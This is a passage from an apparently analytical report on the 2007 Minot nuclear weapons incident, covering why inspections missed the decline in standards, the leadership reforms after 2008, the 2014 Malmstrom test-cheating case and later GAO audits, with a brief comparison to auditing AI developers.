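The panels' warnings may also have made delay easier. In 1995 and 1998 they predicted future harm but said the crews were still good, so a chief of staff with aircraft flying over Iraq and the Balkans could postpone action without ignoring any evidence of immediate danger. The recommendations mostly concerned expertise, careers and Pentagon offices. None of those the Defense Science Board quotes deals with payload checks or custody records, so the Air Force might have followed all the recommendations without changing Minot's procedures.

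Kristensen complained that the 2008 investigators had largely failed to explain why the military responded so badly to 15 years of warnings. He noted that commanders and airmen at the bases had been punished, and asked who was responsible "upstairs". Spencer and colleagues record that the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff were later forced to resign. Their resignations extended the punishment to senior leaders but did little to explain why earlier leaders had let each remedy lapse.

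### The Navy and the missile force

The Defense Science Board found that the rank of the officers in charge of the nuclear mission had fallen in the Navy Staff much as it had in the Air Staff. Yet little had changed in the submarine force or in Strategic Systems Programs, the organization under a rear admiral that managed the Navy's nuclear missiles and had kept much the same structure since 1957. None of the three reviews reports a Navy error comparable to the Minot flight or the Taiwan shipment. Rank at headquarters may therefore matter less than whether the people who do the work, and the engineers and suppliers who support them, still have one main job.

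The land-based missile force shows why those engineers and suppliers belong in the comparison. The missile wings and the headquarters directly above them also kept a single mission, yet parts for their missiles went to Taiwan. The parts passed through depots and warehouses that the wings did not control, so even an attentive missile crew could do nothing about a mislabeled box in Utah. Schlesinger's task force, citing Donald, noted that at least four organizations shared the critical work of buying and supporting nuclear equipment. The Navy had kept this technical work together, while the Air Force had broken up its nuclear logistics directorate in the 1990s.

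A wing could also devote every working hour to the nuclear mission and still have few people who knew it well, so its level of focus would not reveal a loss of expertise. Schlesinger's task force found that the Air Force moved a very large number of young missile officers into space operations after their first tour, and most stayed there. None of the officers who had entered in 1993 was a missile maintenance specialist. At one missile wing, 80% to 90% of the security force was serving a first enlistment.

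Peyer's team at the US Air Force cautioned that the size and diversity of the service's nuclear enterprise made a direct comparison with the Navy difficult. That is fair, and a comparison of only two services and two accidents cannot settle much. Still, it gives better reason to worry about losing dedicated support organizations than about losing generals.

### Hindsight and advocacy

The earlier warnings are some evidence that the criticism was not just hindsight, but the Defense Science Board chose which warnings to quote. One came from its own task force under a previous name, and the others came from panels of the same Board, so the reports from 1995, 1998, 2006 and 2008 agree less independently than they appear to. A committee responsible for nuclear weapons safety will probably conclude in most years that the subject gets too little attention, whether or not an accident is coming.

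The Air Force's 1998 staff report is better evidence because it came from inside the organization, nine years before the accident. Kristensen provides another check because he was an outsider who did not want the nuclear mission revived. He found many of the warnings while researching a report published in 2005, so the pattern was visible from outside at the time.

Six of the 11 members of Welch's task force were retired generals or admirals, and three worked for the defense contractors Northrop Grumman and Science Applications International Corporation. People with this background were well placed to notice that standards had slipped, but they were also likely to treat the Cold War as normal. They started their main comparison in 1990, when SAC still existed and the nuclear forces were far larger, which made almost any later year look like neglect.

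Kristensen saw a conflict of interest between scrutinizing the nuclear mission and promoting it. The panels had found that nuclear weapons no longer received the attention they required, and to restore it they recommended more exercises and a rotation in which one bomber squadron at a time would concentrate on nuclear work. He thought they had missed a simpler remedy, removing nuclear weapons from the bomber bases and ending the bombers' nuclear mission. In his view, crews might be performing poorly because the world no longer needed the mission, and no speech from headquarters would make them believe in it.

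In a later essay, *The Minot Investigations*, Kristensen directed this criticism mainly at the second report from Schlesinger's task force, which covered the whole Department of Defense. That report called for a successor to the nuclear-armed Tomahawk cruise missile and defended keeping American nuclear bombs in Europe. He blamed the instructions from Gates, who had asked the panel to examine how the military controlled its weapons and to bolster international understanding of the deterrent's role.

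The first report followed the same instructions and partly shares the problem. For instance, Schlesinger's task force treated the lack of a plan to replace the B-52's aging cruise missiles as another sign that the Air Force had devalued the mission. A new missile might have raised morale, but it has little to do with whether crews check what is inside their current missiles.

Kristensen's objection weakens the case for the remedies more than it weakens the findings. He agreed that attention had dwindled, and figures such as 13 empty posts out of 31 do not depend on anyone's view of deterrence. The Defense Science Board also reasonably answered him by arguing that the weapons needed intense care as long as the country had them, while declining to debate what they were for. That argument applies to a shrinking mission as much as a growing one, and perhaps more, because people have less reason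 to stay alert in a job they expect to disappear.

The disagreement over exercises is harder to resolve. Kristensen pointed out that more training with nuclear weapons means more handling, and so more chances for something to go wrong, while the panels expected practice to make each movement safer. Both effects are probably real, and none of the panels estimated which was larger.

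## Inspection records: why passing inspections did not reveal the decline

Inspectors gave the bomb wing at Minot their highest grade about 14 months before the warheads left the base. They visited each wing regularly and watched its people handle weapons, so if attention to the nuclear mission was fading, they should have been the first to see the effect on the crews' work.

### What the inspections tested

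The Air Force called its technical inspections nuclear surety inspections. Every 18 months, a team from each unit's own command inspected the unit and passed or failed it. About every five years, inspectors from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), a Pentagon agency outside the Air Force, joined the inspection and watched the same work. They wrote their own report, but the Air Force team alone decided the grade.

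Readiness inspections, which tested the wartime mission, were demanding under SAC. According to the Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008), each unit had to prepare its full force within a time limit every 18 months. Its crews then took off, refueled, navigated to a target and flew a simulated attack, which the inspectors scored.

Bomber units had no readiness inspections from SAC's closure in 1992 until 1996. In 1995 Welch's task force, then under an earlier name, raised the matter with the commander of Air Combat Command, which brought the inspections back but held them only every 36 months. Schlesinger's task force found that the Air Force's written minimum was even lower, at one inspection every five years, so an airman could complete an assignment at a nuclear unit without going through one.

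### The grades at Minot and across the force

The last surety inspection at Minot before the accident ran from May 30 to June 13, 2006. The bomb wing and the missile wing both received the top rating, "satisfactory", according to Johnson's *Team Minot achieves NSIs highest ratings*, an article from the base's public affairs office. The headline therefore meant only that both wings had passed.

Raaberg told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had reviewed inspections back to 1996. He found some ordinary noncompliance, which units usually corrected during the visit or soon after, but nothing that pointed to the failures of August 2007.

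The bomb wing lost its nuclear certification after the flight and regained it in March 2008. That May, more than 140 inspectors evaluated the wing for nearly ten days, according to Air Combat Command's *Defense Nuclear Surety Inspection conducted at Minot* (2008). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the wing failed because of problems with security and the movement of weapons. The detailed findings are classified, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Air Force Grapples with Nuclear Weapons Security* cites an *Air Force Times* report that security broke down during simulated attacks, including some on weapons storage areas. About 35 inspectors returned in August and passed the wing, according to Air Combat Command's *Minot successfully completes re-inspection* (2008).

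The wing passed in 2006, when few people were worried about it, and failed in 2008 after months of extra training and scrutiny. Its standards may have slipped during the months without certification, but it seems more likely that the inspectors were looking harder.

Schlesinger's task force published the results of all Air Force surety inspections from 1988 to July 2008. The table groups them by period.

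| Period | Inspections | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1991 | 149 | 126 | 85% |
| 1992–1998 | 153 | 130 | 85% |
| 1999–2005 | 104 | 77 | 74% |
| 2006–2007 | 18 | 18 | 100% |
| 2008, to July | 16 | 13 | 81% |

Pass rates vary more between individual years than between periods. Only five of ten units passed in 2003, but 14 of 15 passed in 2004. The perfect record of 18 passes came in the fiscal year of the accident and the one before it. The task force wrote of the whole series that "something is clearly wrong". If each unit had an 85% chance of passing, 18 passes in a row would happen about 5% of the time, and at the 74% rate of the preceding seven years, less than 1% of the time. The run is suspicious but not conclusive, because anyone who searches 21 years of figures will find some unusual run.

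The steady pass rate in earlier years may be more revealing. Units passed at the same rate in SAC's last years as in the years after it closed, although all three of the 2008 panels believed attention had fallen. A pass rate depends on both the strictness of the inspectors and the quality of the units, so it would hardly change if both declined together.

Senator Warner asked in writing whether the record was an indictment of the inspection system. Raaberg replied that it was not, because surety inspections assess whether a particular unit complies with the standards and were never meant to measure the health of the whole force or a change in its culture. He also thought that inspections had done a lot to keep airmen focused on nuclear work after the Cold War. His argument is a fair defense of inspectors for missing the decline in promotions and headquarters posts, but it is weak for Minot,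 where particular units broke rules in work that surety inspectors regularly examined: taking weapons out of storage, towing them, loading them and handing them to an aircrew.

Welch's explanation was more critical of the leadership. He wrote that the inspectors had done their assigned job to their leaders' apparent satisfaction, and that nobody had committed to making the tests hard enough to expose the deficiencies.

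### Notice, partial tests and uneven standards

SAC's inspectors used to arrive with less than an hour's warning. By 2008, scheduled visits had almost entirely replaced surprise ones, and Schlesinger's task force described the resulting cycle, in which each unit prepared hard for its inspection, stood down for a long period, and then prepared for the next. Units got 72 hours' warning even of inspections that the Air Force called "no-notice". That is enough time to remind everyone to look through the missile's window, although some officers argued that a unit could do little to prepare in three days.

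Peyer's review found that commanders could know the date of a surety inspection up to 18 months ahead. They could choose their best people and equipment for it, and often negotiated the timing. Raaberg found no evidence that commanders had hand-picked people or equipment for the inspections he reviewed, though this would be hard to detect from an inspection report. Squadron, group and wing leaders split almost evenly when Peyer's team asked whether inspection results reflected a unit's real capability. Those who said no often suggested unannounced visits.

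The readiness inspections had also become easier. The Defense Science Board's report on the Minot flight found that a wing sometimes had to prepare only one aircraft. That was presumably the low end, since the Board's later inspection study gives a full squadron as the normal requirement. Even a squadron was a much smaller test than SAC's, and Welch told the senators that these inspections no longer really demonstrated readiness.

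Air Combat Command tried to compensate for the long gaps between readiness inspections by adding some readiness tasks, such as loading a bomber, to the surety inspections. But crews performed these tasks separately and without a deadline, so the inspections did not show whether they could do the whole job quickly. The Board thought the added tasks served neither purpose, since they took time from the technical checks and gave commanders false confidence that inspectors had tested the wing's wartime performance.

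Standards varied because each major command ran its own inspections. Peyer's team at the US Air Force found that the commands' inspectors applied the surety criteria differently. The Air Force had no formal qualifications or training course for inspectors. The only available course, DTRA's, held its first class in April 2008, after the accident. Up to half of a typical team was on loan from other organizations. Schlesinger's task force found that inspectors' average experience in nuclear jobs fell from 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 years in 2007. Over the same period, the pass rate rose from half to all. Less experienced inspectors might have missed more problems, but the pass rate jumped in 2004, too early for the loss of experience to explain much of the jump.

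Part of the difficulty was that in the early 1990s the Air Force replaced its detailed regulations with instructions that set out what to do but often not how. Inspectors and the supervisors they were inspecting then argued about what the text meant. Navy inspectors had to support every finding with a specific passage in an instruction or manual. They needed only 12 to 15 people and three or four days to inspect a submarine crew, while the Air Force sent 65 to 80 people to a base for six to eight days, though a submarine crew is much smaller than a wing. The Board found a consensus among sailors of all ranks that the Navy's inspections worked, but it examined the Navy in less depth because nobody had complained.

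### When two teams judged the same units

Between September 2007 and April 2008, Air Force teams conducted 21 surety inspections and passed 20 of the units. At the late Cold War pass rate of 85%, at least 20 of 21 units would pass about 15% of the time. The number alone is therefore less remarkable than the Defense Science Board suggests, which considered it scarcely believable even for the years when attention to nuclear weapons was at its height.

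Better evidence comes from DTRA's inspectors, who took part in these inspections and judged five of the units unsatisfactory. Both agencies were judging the same units on the same dates, so differences in crews or preparation cannot explain the gap between their ratings. The two agencies had long disagreed about standards, and DTRA may have been too strict, but the Board's visits support the harsher view. Weeks after the accident, the Board found continuing confusion and questionable practices in bomber units.

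DTRA's dissent had no effect on the grades. Its reports also went to officials well below the senior leaders responsible for the inspection system, and those officials passed problems upward only case by case. A secretary or chief of staff could therefore see a nearly perfect record without learning that the outside inspectors disagreed with it.

The Board considered having DTRA lead a fully independent inspection every three years, but concluded that this would give a more objective view of the units while doing little to improve the Air Force's own teams. It preferred to have DTRA evaluate the inspectors at every surety inspection and report to the service's leaders and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could still order special inspections. The drawback is that DTRA would no longer routinely grade the units itself, and the disagreement over those five units was known only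 because DTRA had graded them separately.

The Board proposed a combined inspection of units at least every 18 months. The wing would first prepare its force under realistic time pressure while both sets of inspectors watched, then undergo the slower technical checks. The Board also wanted inspectors to stop acting as mentors, because mentoring may make them too sympathetic to grade fairly.

### When inspections became the problem

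By 2010 the Air Force had gone to the other extreme and was inspecting its nuclear bases too often. Welch's task force returned to the bases that year and found ten types of inspection and evaluation visit. Its report for the Defense Science Board, *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011), found that Minot had 69 days in 2008 without a major or medium-sized special event, such as an inspection, an exercise or an important visitor. There were 65 in 2009 and 25 in the first eight months of 2010. These figures include weekends and holidays, so events took place even on some of the year's 104 weekend days. Wing commanders also added exercises of their own, and one wanted a monthly rehearsal of preparing his bombers for war.

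In Europe, 80 to 90 inspectors might inspect a unit of fewer than 150 people. Eight or ten of them sometimes watched two technicians do one job, and getting the inspectors into an aircraft shelter under the proper procedure could take an hour and a half. Before a task that normally took 30 minutes, technicians had to record every scratch on battered training weapons, which could take more than an hour. If inspectors were chatting and missed a step, they refused to take the technicians' word that it had been done, and at least one unit failed an inspection for this reason.

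The main objection was that the inspections left no time to act on their results. The same people had to prepare for a visit, work through it and correct the defects, often with another visit coming. The visits interfered with maintenance on the B-52s, which were already short of experienced crew chiefs. Almost 48% of the senior sergeants in nuclear weapons maintenance worked at higher headquarters, where they wrote policy for the rest or inspected them. Visits the Air Force had designed to help units had become practice inspections, and several commanders believed headquarters staff used them to protect themselves from the embarrassment of a failure.

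Some generals told the task force that the pressure had to continue until the bases had rebuilt a culture of special care for nuclear work. The Board accepted that intense inspection had been right at first, and judged that the risk of another unauthorized transfer was now near zero. It is hard to know how much the inspections contributed to this, because the Air Force had also changed its rules and priorities over the same period. The Board thought that the operating units had largely recovered and that the worst remaining problems were in supply and support, where people needed better data systems and more staff. It warned against relying on inspections to produce quality work, and reported that airmen took the constant checking as a sign of distrust.

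The Board recommended a gradual return to one surety inspection and one readiness inspection every 18 months, with teams sized to fit the unit. This would still test bomber wings' readiness twice as often as before the accident. Units would receive extra inspections only after a failing grade or a significant negative trend, and wing commanders would be responsible for correcting everything else.

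In *Defense Science Board*, his commentary on the report, Kristensen agreed that the system had "gone amok" and doubted that the zero-defect standard had ever existed. He also noted that the Board did not show how units' inspection grades had changed, so its case rests mostly on interviews and visits. The Board's proposed trigger for extra inspections has a more serious weakness, because it would not have prompted any in 2006, when Minot had a passing grade and the whole force had a perfect record. The proposal depends on making routine inspections good enough to find trouble. The Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review*, published two years after the report, found important improvements in the inspection regime, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line*.

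### Would a better audit have caught the shortcuts?

Nobody tested one style of inspection against another, so the case for each reform depends partly on whether it would have exposed the problems at Minot. That is uncertain too, because the investigators could not determine when most of the shortcuts began, and some may have started after June 2006.

The evidence is strongest for independence, because two teams judged each of 21 inspections. The sample is small and comes from an unusual period. It shows that outsiders graded more harshly, but not that they would have found the particular lapses behind the accident. DTRA's inspectors had visited bomber units before 2007, and the Board found that they too had done little to identify systemic problems.

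The evidence for surprise inspections is mostly the judgment of experienced officers, though the reasoning is sound. An unannounced visit stops a wing from rehearsing for weeks or fielding only its best crew, but a crew can still behave well once the inspectors arrive. For example, it can wait 45 minutes before hitching up a trailer because an inspector is watching. Talking to crews may reveal such habits better, and it was how the Board's investigators discovered the confusion over the word "verify".

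A timed, full-scale test would give crews a reason to skip steps in front of inspectors, which an unhurried demonstration does not. But it would not test for the mistake made at Minot, where crews expected dummy warheads, because everyone in a rehearsal for nuclear war expects live ones. To test for that mistake, an inspector would have had to put a marked training payload on a pylon that the paperwork listed as carrying no warheads, and see whether anyone noticed.

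Inspectors most need to look at actual practice where the rule itself has weakened. Once the rules no longer required signed custody transfers and were vague about how to mark harmless pylons, a wing could pass on both points with far weaker controls than it once had. The Board could find no surety inspection that had questioned the change in custody practice, even though the change meant that a single mistake could defeat the system. To catch this, inspectors would have needed to ask what the procedure was supposed to prevent and whether it still did. An auditor of an AI developer needs to ask the same, since the company writes its own safety framework and can relax it.

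## The record of reform: what new leadership structures changed after 2008

In June 2008, Gates asked for the resignations of Michael Wynne, the Air Force's civilian secretary, and General T. Michael Moseley, its chief of staff. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, no armed service had ever lost its top civilian and top officer at once. Air Combat Command had already removed the commander of the bomb wing at Minot and several officers below that level. Gates blamed Wynne and Moseley for letting a lax culture develop around the nuclear mission, citing the Minot flight and the Taiwan shipment. The magazine attributes the shipment largely to the Defense Logistics Agency, which neither man ran.

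The dismissals and the reorganization that followed were based on the assumption that the reviewers had found the right cause. If crews had stopped checking missiles because no senior person was responsible for the nuclear mission, then putting someone in charge of it should have improved the crews' work. The effect of that change is hard to isolate because the Air Force also changed its rules, training and inspections over the same few years. But the land-based missile force offers a rough comparison, because its wings had kept a single mission all along.

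### Rival designs for a mission owner

The reviewers agreed that the mission needed more attention from senior people but disagreed about how much to rebuild. The Defense Science Board considered putting all the Air Force's nuclear forces under one numbered air force, the level of headquarters directly above the wings. It saw some attraction in the idea, but several commands would have to reorganize at once, which would almost certainly have side effects and might delay the repairs the bomber bases needed immediately.

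The Board's alternative relied on people paying attention to what they must answer for every day. Strategic Command planned for nuclear war with B-52s but controlled none of them in peacetime, so its staff could do their daily work without asking what condition the bombers were in. The Board proposed that the B-52 squadrons take turns in the nuclear role. The squadron on duty would train for that mission and come under Strategic Command's Air Force component. At any given time, a squadron, its wing and the headquarters above them would all have real nuclear work to do. Eighth Air Force would regain responsibility for daily B-52 operations, and the main headquarters staffs would each gain a general or admiral who worked on nuclear matters every day.

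Schlesinger's task force supported the rotation but thought that anything short of a major reorganization would leave some of the root causes in place. Its argument was largely about money and people. Air Combat Command also had more than a thousand conventional aircraft, many of them in demand for Iraq and Afghanistan, and the nuclear mission competed with them for the same budget. The panel heard that for eight years, work on the B-52's electrical systems had been the first item below the cutoff on the command's priority list. One bomb wing had 67% of its authorized crew chiefs and could not fly about a fifth of its training flights. A commander responsible mainly for nuclear weapons would presumably have pressed harder for money and people.

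The panel therefore wanted to rename Air Force Space Command as Air Force Strategic Command and give it the missiles and every bomber, including the B-1s, which no longer carried nuclear weapons. A four-star general would be in charge. Eighth Air Force would hand over its other missions and become, in effect, a bomber command.

This design would have only partly unified the nuclear mission. The new command would have kept the space forces, although the panel had blamed much of the decline on placing nuclear missions in organizations that focused mainly on other work. The storage areas would have gone to the command responsible for supply and engineering, so the new command would not have controlled the building where the Minot error began. The panel saw a benefit in this separation, because the storage commander would have to hand over each weapon formally, and a transfer between two organizations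 adds a check.

Neither panel had evidence from a comparable reorganization, apart from the memory of SAC. The Board's plan would have been quicker and less disruptive. But the special nuclear directorate of the 1990s had shown how easily the Air Force could dilute a small office. A major command is harder to abolish, though the Air Force had abolished SAC in 1992.

### What the Air Force adopted, and what the Pentagon did not

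The Air Force at first preferred to work within its existing structure. By October 24, 2008, it had published a plan with more than 100 actions and decided to create a new command instead of renaming an old one. Air Force Global Strike Command began operating in August 2009. It took the missiles from Space Command, which kept the space forces, and the nuclear bomber mission from Air Combat Command. This made it closer to a command dedicated to the nuclear mission than the one Schlesinger's panel had proposed, but its first commanders were three-star generals instead of four-star generals.

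The second report from Schlesinger's task force, *Review of the DoD Nuclear Mission* (2008), lists the other main changes. The Air Force created a Nuclear Oversight Board and a headquarters office, known as A10, that dealt only with nuclear matters. It combined supply and engineering work in its Nuclear Weapons Center and began to track nuclear components individually, which addressed the weakness behind the Taiwan shipment. It acted on 30 of the panel's 33 recommendations. The other three concerned sending key nuclear staff on overseas deployments, and the Air Force promised to authorize more posts instead. The Air Force also planned to keep the Board's rotation, giving each of four squadrons a four-month turn in the nuclear role every 16 months.

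The level of focus rose again, though not equally everywhere.

| Organization | 1990 | 2007 | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Staff | Two-star general | Colonel | Three-star general (2026) |
| Air Force major command | Four-star general | Colonel | Three-star general, then four-star from 2015 |
| Joint command for nuclear forces | Four-star general | Colonel or Navy captain | One-star general or admiral (2008) |
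| Pentagon policy office | Deputy assistant secretary | Mid-level civil servant | Deputy assistant secretary who also covers missile defense (2014) |

The recovery on the Air Staff has lasted. The officer who testified to Congress on the service's nuclear budget in April 2026 was a lieutenant general and deputy chief of staff for nuclear matters, according to the title page of *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (Gebara, 2026). That is a higher rank than the equivalent post had in 1990, when the force was much larger.

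The civilian side of the Pentagon changed less. The Secretary of Defense had just dismissed two men for neglect, and the second Schlesinger report found the same neglect in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. About 40 offices there dealt with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and the mission had "no primary owner". The post of assistant to the secretary for nuclear, chemical and biological programs had twice been vacant for several years within a decade. The main nuclear policy office took on space and information operations in 2005 and 2006 without gaining staff. In 2007 a reorganization placed it under the assistant secretary for special operations and eliminated a small team that had analyzed commanders' nuclear plans.

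The panel said this inattention had contributed to the decline in the Air Force. Wynne and Moseley had therefore neglected a mission their superiors also neglected, which makes the dismissals look less like a complete answer. The panel recommended a new assistant secretary of defense for deterrence, who would oversee nuclear policy and argue for nuclear programs in the budget. The Defense Science Board had wanted a similar official with direct access to the secretary. Yet six years later, outside reviewers found no office that coordinated the secretary's nuclear staff.

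It is hard to say how much the new Global Strike Command improved weapons handling. The command had little to do with the most direct repairs. The Air Force had already supplemented its instructions to correct the specific deficiencies behind the Minot flight by the time the Defense Science Board reported in early 2008, and the command opened about a year and a half later. Its contribution would have been to keep the repaired rules from eroding again. None of the later reviews describes a second flight of unnoticed warheads, but that is weak evidence, because the shortcuts at Minot had also built up for years before anything went wrong.

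### Why the missile crews cheated

In January 2014, the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their proficiency tests. By the end of the month, the Air Force's new secretary, Deborah Lee James, said 92 officers were involved, nearly half of the launch officers at the base. Some had cheated, and others had known and kept quiet. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom, and the wing commander resigned.

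In the Defense Science Board's account of 2007, the missile wings were the healthy part of the Air Force's nuclear forces. They already had most of what the Board wanted for the bombers, and their missiles were assigned to Strategic Command at all times. From 2009 they also had the single command that Schlesinger's panel favored. Even together, these arrangements were not enough to prevent officers at Malmstrom from cheating.

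Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces, one internal and one independent. The independent review, which the Department of Defense (2014) received in June, examined the Malmstrom case and a similar one in the Navy. It traced the cheating to a change in the tests, which had started as a way to check whether an officer could do the job and had become events that could decide a career. Officers badly wanted the highest scores but saw little connection between the questions and the work.

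High scores were more valuable because they offered a way to spend less time on crew duty, the work they were supposed to measure. A missile crew member went on duty in an underground launch center about eight times a month, while an instructor did so only twice. Officers also believed that spending less time on crew duty improved their chances of staying in the missile career field, and according to the reviewers they had considerable evidence for this. B-52 pilots have the opposite incentive, since a copilot needs 600 flying hours and at least 60 B-52 flights to become an aircraft commander.

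Schlesinger's first report had already described the poor career prospects. In 2013 the Air Force separated the missile field from space operations, where most young missile officers used to go next. The missile field had no room for everyone who wanted to stay, and the space field no longer had enough openings for the rest. Fewer than 100 officers a year needed another route, so the reviewers thought the Air Force could offer each of them three choices and guarantee one.

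The missile force's leaders thus paid it plenty of attention, but much of that attention wrongly went to test scores. Crews at Minot had skipped a check because they thought its result was obvious, whereas officers at Malmstrom cheated on tests because the results mattered too much. A commander who looked only at the scores would have thought the Malmstrom crews were excellent, however closely he followed them.

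The Malmstrom case is hard to classify as drift. The purpose of the tests had changed gradually, which is consistent with drift. But the rule against cheating had not weakened, and the officers knew they were breaking it, so they were closer to the "amoral calculator" than the crews at Minot were. Still, nearly half the officers at the base took part or stayed silent, so cheating had probably come to seem normal as well. The review gives no date for the start of the cheating, so it cannot show that earlier officers were more honest.

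The Navy case is stronger evidence against relying on rank to solve such problems. Sailors at a reactor training unit in Charleston, South Carolina, cheated on a qualification exam required for promotion to chief petty officer. They routinely worked 12-hour days and then studied for the exam. The director of Naval Reactors, a four-star admiral, oversees reactor training, so these sailors already had the kind of senior, specialized leader that reformers wanted for the Air Force. Reactor training differs from handling weapons, but the tests and pressures were very similar.

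### Leaders' promises and the crews' daily work

The Department of Defense's reviewers visited six Navy and seven Air Force field units, as well as headquarters and support organizations. They found proud and committed people working unsustainable hours. They also found what they called a "say-do gap", in which leaders said the nuclear mission was uniquely important but the people doing it waited months or years for parts, repairs and qualified colleagues.

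Minot was one of the clearest examples. The Air Force added a squadron of B-52s there in about 2011 without any new buildings, and three years later it was still constructing the squadron's maintenance facility. Many of the senior sergeants who supervised B-52 maintenance had never worked on the aircraft before. In the missile fields, some launch centers had repair orders more than five years old. Test equipment was unreliable, so maintenance teams carried spare sets to remote sites in the hope that one would work. Waiting for parts lengthened workdays that already ran 14 or 16 hours.

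Senior leaders could miss these problems because the crews' extra effort kept the missiles on alert and the submarines going to sea. Staffing reports were no more informative. In one case that the reviewers considered typical, a unit was close to 100% staffed but had only 40% of its authorized journeymen and supervisors and 140% of its authorized apprentices. Filling the extra posts that the Air Force had promised in 2008 with beginners would not have helped much, because the experienced staff had no time to train them.

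Micromanagement made the shortages worse. After each failure, someone added a procedure to prevent a repeat, until wing commanders could not comply with all of their orders. In 2013 the commander of Strategic Command, General Robert Kehler, told reporters that "perfection is really the standard", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A year later, Kehler was one of the reviewers who complained that the demand for perfection in small things was endangering the mission. The two positions are compatible, since perfection is a reasonable goal for handling warheads but not for every medical record. People further down the chain of command seem to have had trouble distinguishing between the two kinds of task.

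By 2014, staff running the screening program for people with access to nuclear weapons were temporarily suspending people for a sprained ankle, a broken finger or an eye appointment. Some conscientious people avoided medical care because they did not want to leave their team short, and others claimed to be stressed to get out of unpleasant duty. The Department of Defense had already removed most of the excessive requirements from its directive, but the reviewers found no commander who had stopped following them.

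Practice had become stricter than the written rule, which was drift in the opposite direction from Minot. Most commanders admitted the extra steps protected them from inspectors and did little for safety. The reviewers thought the burden of inspections had grown faster after the reforms of 2007 and 2008. The reforms cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Navy crews made many of the same complaints.

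The review is better at describing how the work felt than at measuring how common each problem was. Its members mostly listened, and they said they were as interested in perceptions as in facts. They could not verify the widespread belief that initial training had worsened. The review repeated some of the conclusions that Welch's Defense Science Board task force had reached in 2008 and 2011, which is unsurprising because Welch was one of the review's two chairmen.

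The reviewers accepted that the reforms had repaired broken processes and improved discipline. Their main diagnosis was that attention had soon faded in many areas because nobody senior enough was clearly in charge of the nuclear mission. The only four-star general directly responsible for the Air Force's nuclear forces was the chief of staff, who also had to run the rest of the service. The Air Force had considered Global Strike Command too small for a four-star commander, but the reviewers strongly preferred that it have one, and the Air Force gave it one in 2015.

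Stated this way, the diagnosis is difficult to disprove, because any improvement after the Air Force appoints an owner can be credited to ownership and any failure can be blamed on the owner's rank being too low. The review also contains a more testable version. It lists ten major nuclear activities in the Air Force, from bombers to test equipment, and shows that responsibility for them was divided among 12 organizations. At least four program offices supported the nuclear bombers. Global Strike Command was accountable for the performance of crews but lacked the authority and resources to match, because others controlled much of the crews' equipment, spare parts and staffing.

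On this reading, the new command fixed problems that a commander could solve with attention and orders, but struggled when another organization had to spend money or release people. This explains the complaints about broken equipment better than the cheating, because Global Strike Command could have changed the purpose of its own tests at any time, even under a three-star commander.

### What later audits measured

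The 2014 reviews produced 175 recommendations, which the Pentagon divided into 247 separate actions. Congress had its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), track their progress. In July 2016, GAO reported that 199 of the actions were still in progress. That December, the Pentagon's cost assessment office told the services to judge their progress with performance measures and milestones, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017). The remaining work went slowly. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) reported that the Pentagon had closed nine more actions since March 2020 and proposed another 11 for closure.

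Some of this slowness was deliberate, because officials had designed certain actions to stay open until they could see whether the problem had gone away. The more serious difficulty was that they often could not tell. The Pentagon relied heavily on surveys of unit working climate to find out whether conditions had improved for the troops who guard nuclear weapons. GAO's auditors found data entry errors, missing data and low response rates in the surveys for 2014 to 2019, and judged the data unreliable for this purpose. Seven years after the reviews, the department could list what it had done for the guards, but it could not tell from these surveys whether their morale had improved.

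Senior Pentagon officials continued to oversee the reforms, but through three successive bodies. Hagel created the first in 2014 to see the reforms through, and GAO complained in 2018 that its role was unclear. In January 2021 the Pentagon handed oversight to a second body, which GAO criticized for much the same reason, and by 2022 a third had replaced it. This resembles the cycle of lapsing remedies that Welch described to the Senate in 2008. An important difference is that the secretary or deputy secretary has taken part in all three bodies. By November 2023 the Pentagon had also satisfied all four of GAO's 2021 recommendations, including one to set out how it would monitor long-standing problems.

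These audits mostly cover management, such as whether officials completed an action, defined a role or chose a sensible measure. They provide little evidence of whether crews follow the handling procedures on an ordinary night. The public evidence on that still comes mainly from visits by the Defense Science Board in 2010 and the independent review in 2014.

The most recent audits cover the replacement of the Minuteman III missile with the Sentinel. The Air Force will have to operate the old missiles while it installs the new ones, which will put extra demands on the same maintenance crews and guards. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) found that the Air Force had written planning documents for the transition but no plan for managing its risks. It also found gaps in the training and staffing of the security forces, one of the areas the 2014 reviews were meant to repair. The Air Force agreed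 to write a risk plan and, as of August 2025, hoped to finish it in 2026. In February 2026, the auditors still reported that the Air Force had an overall strategy but lacked detailed tools for identifying and responding to risks, according to Military Times (2026).

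## Theory and experiments: why checks decay when nothing goes wrong

The investigators of the Minot flight could not show that fading attention makes crews skip checks, because nobody had counted skipped checks at bases where nothing went wrong. Sociologists and engineers have proposed several ways fading attention could have this effect, mostly after studying other accidents. Psychologists, and recently AI researchers, have tested parts of these explanations by experimentally comparing groups that differ in only one or two respects.

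### Five accounts of how careful organizations fail

Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986. In Barkett and colleagues' summary, engineers had seen for years that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets were eroding, and they documented and discussed the damage openly. But every shuttle came back, and NASA gradually took the safe returns as evidence that some erosion was acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the cold might make the seals fail. NASA had once required evidence that a flight was safe, but by then the engineers had to prove that this one was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

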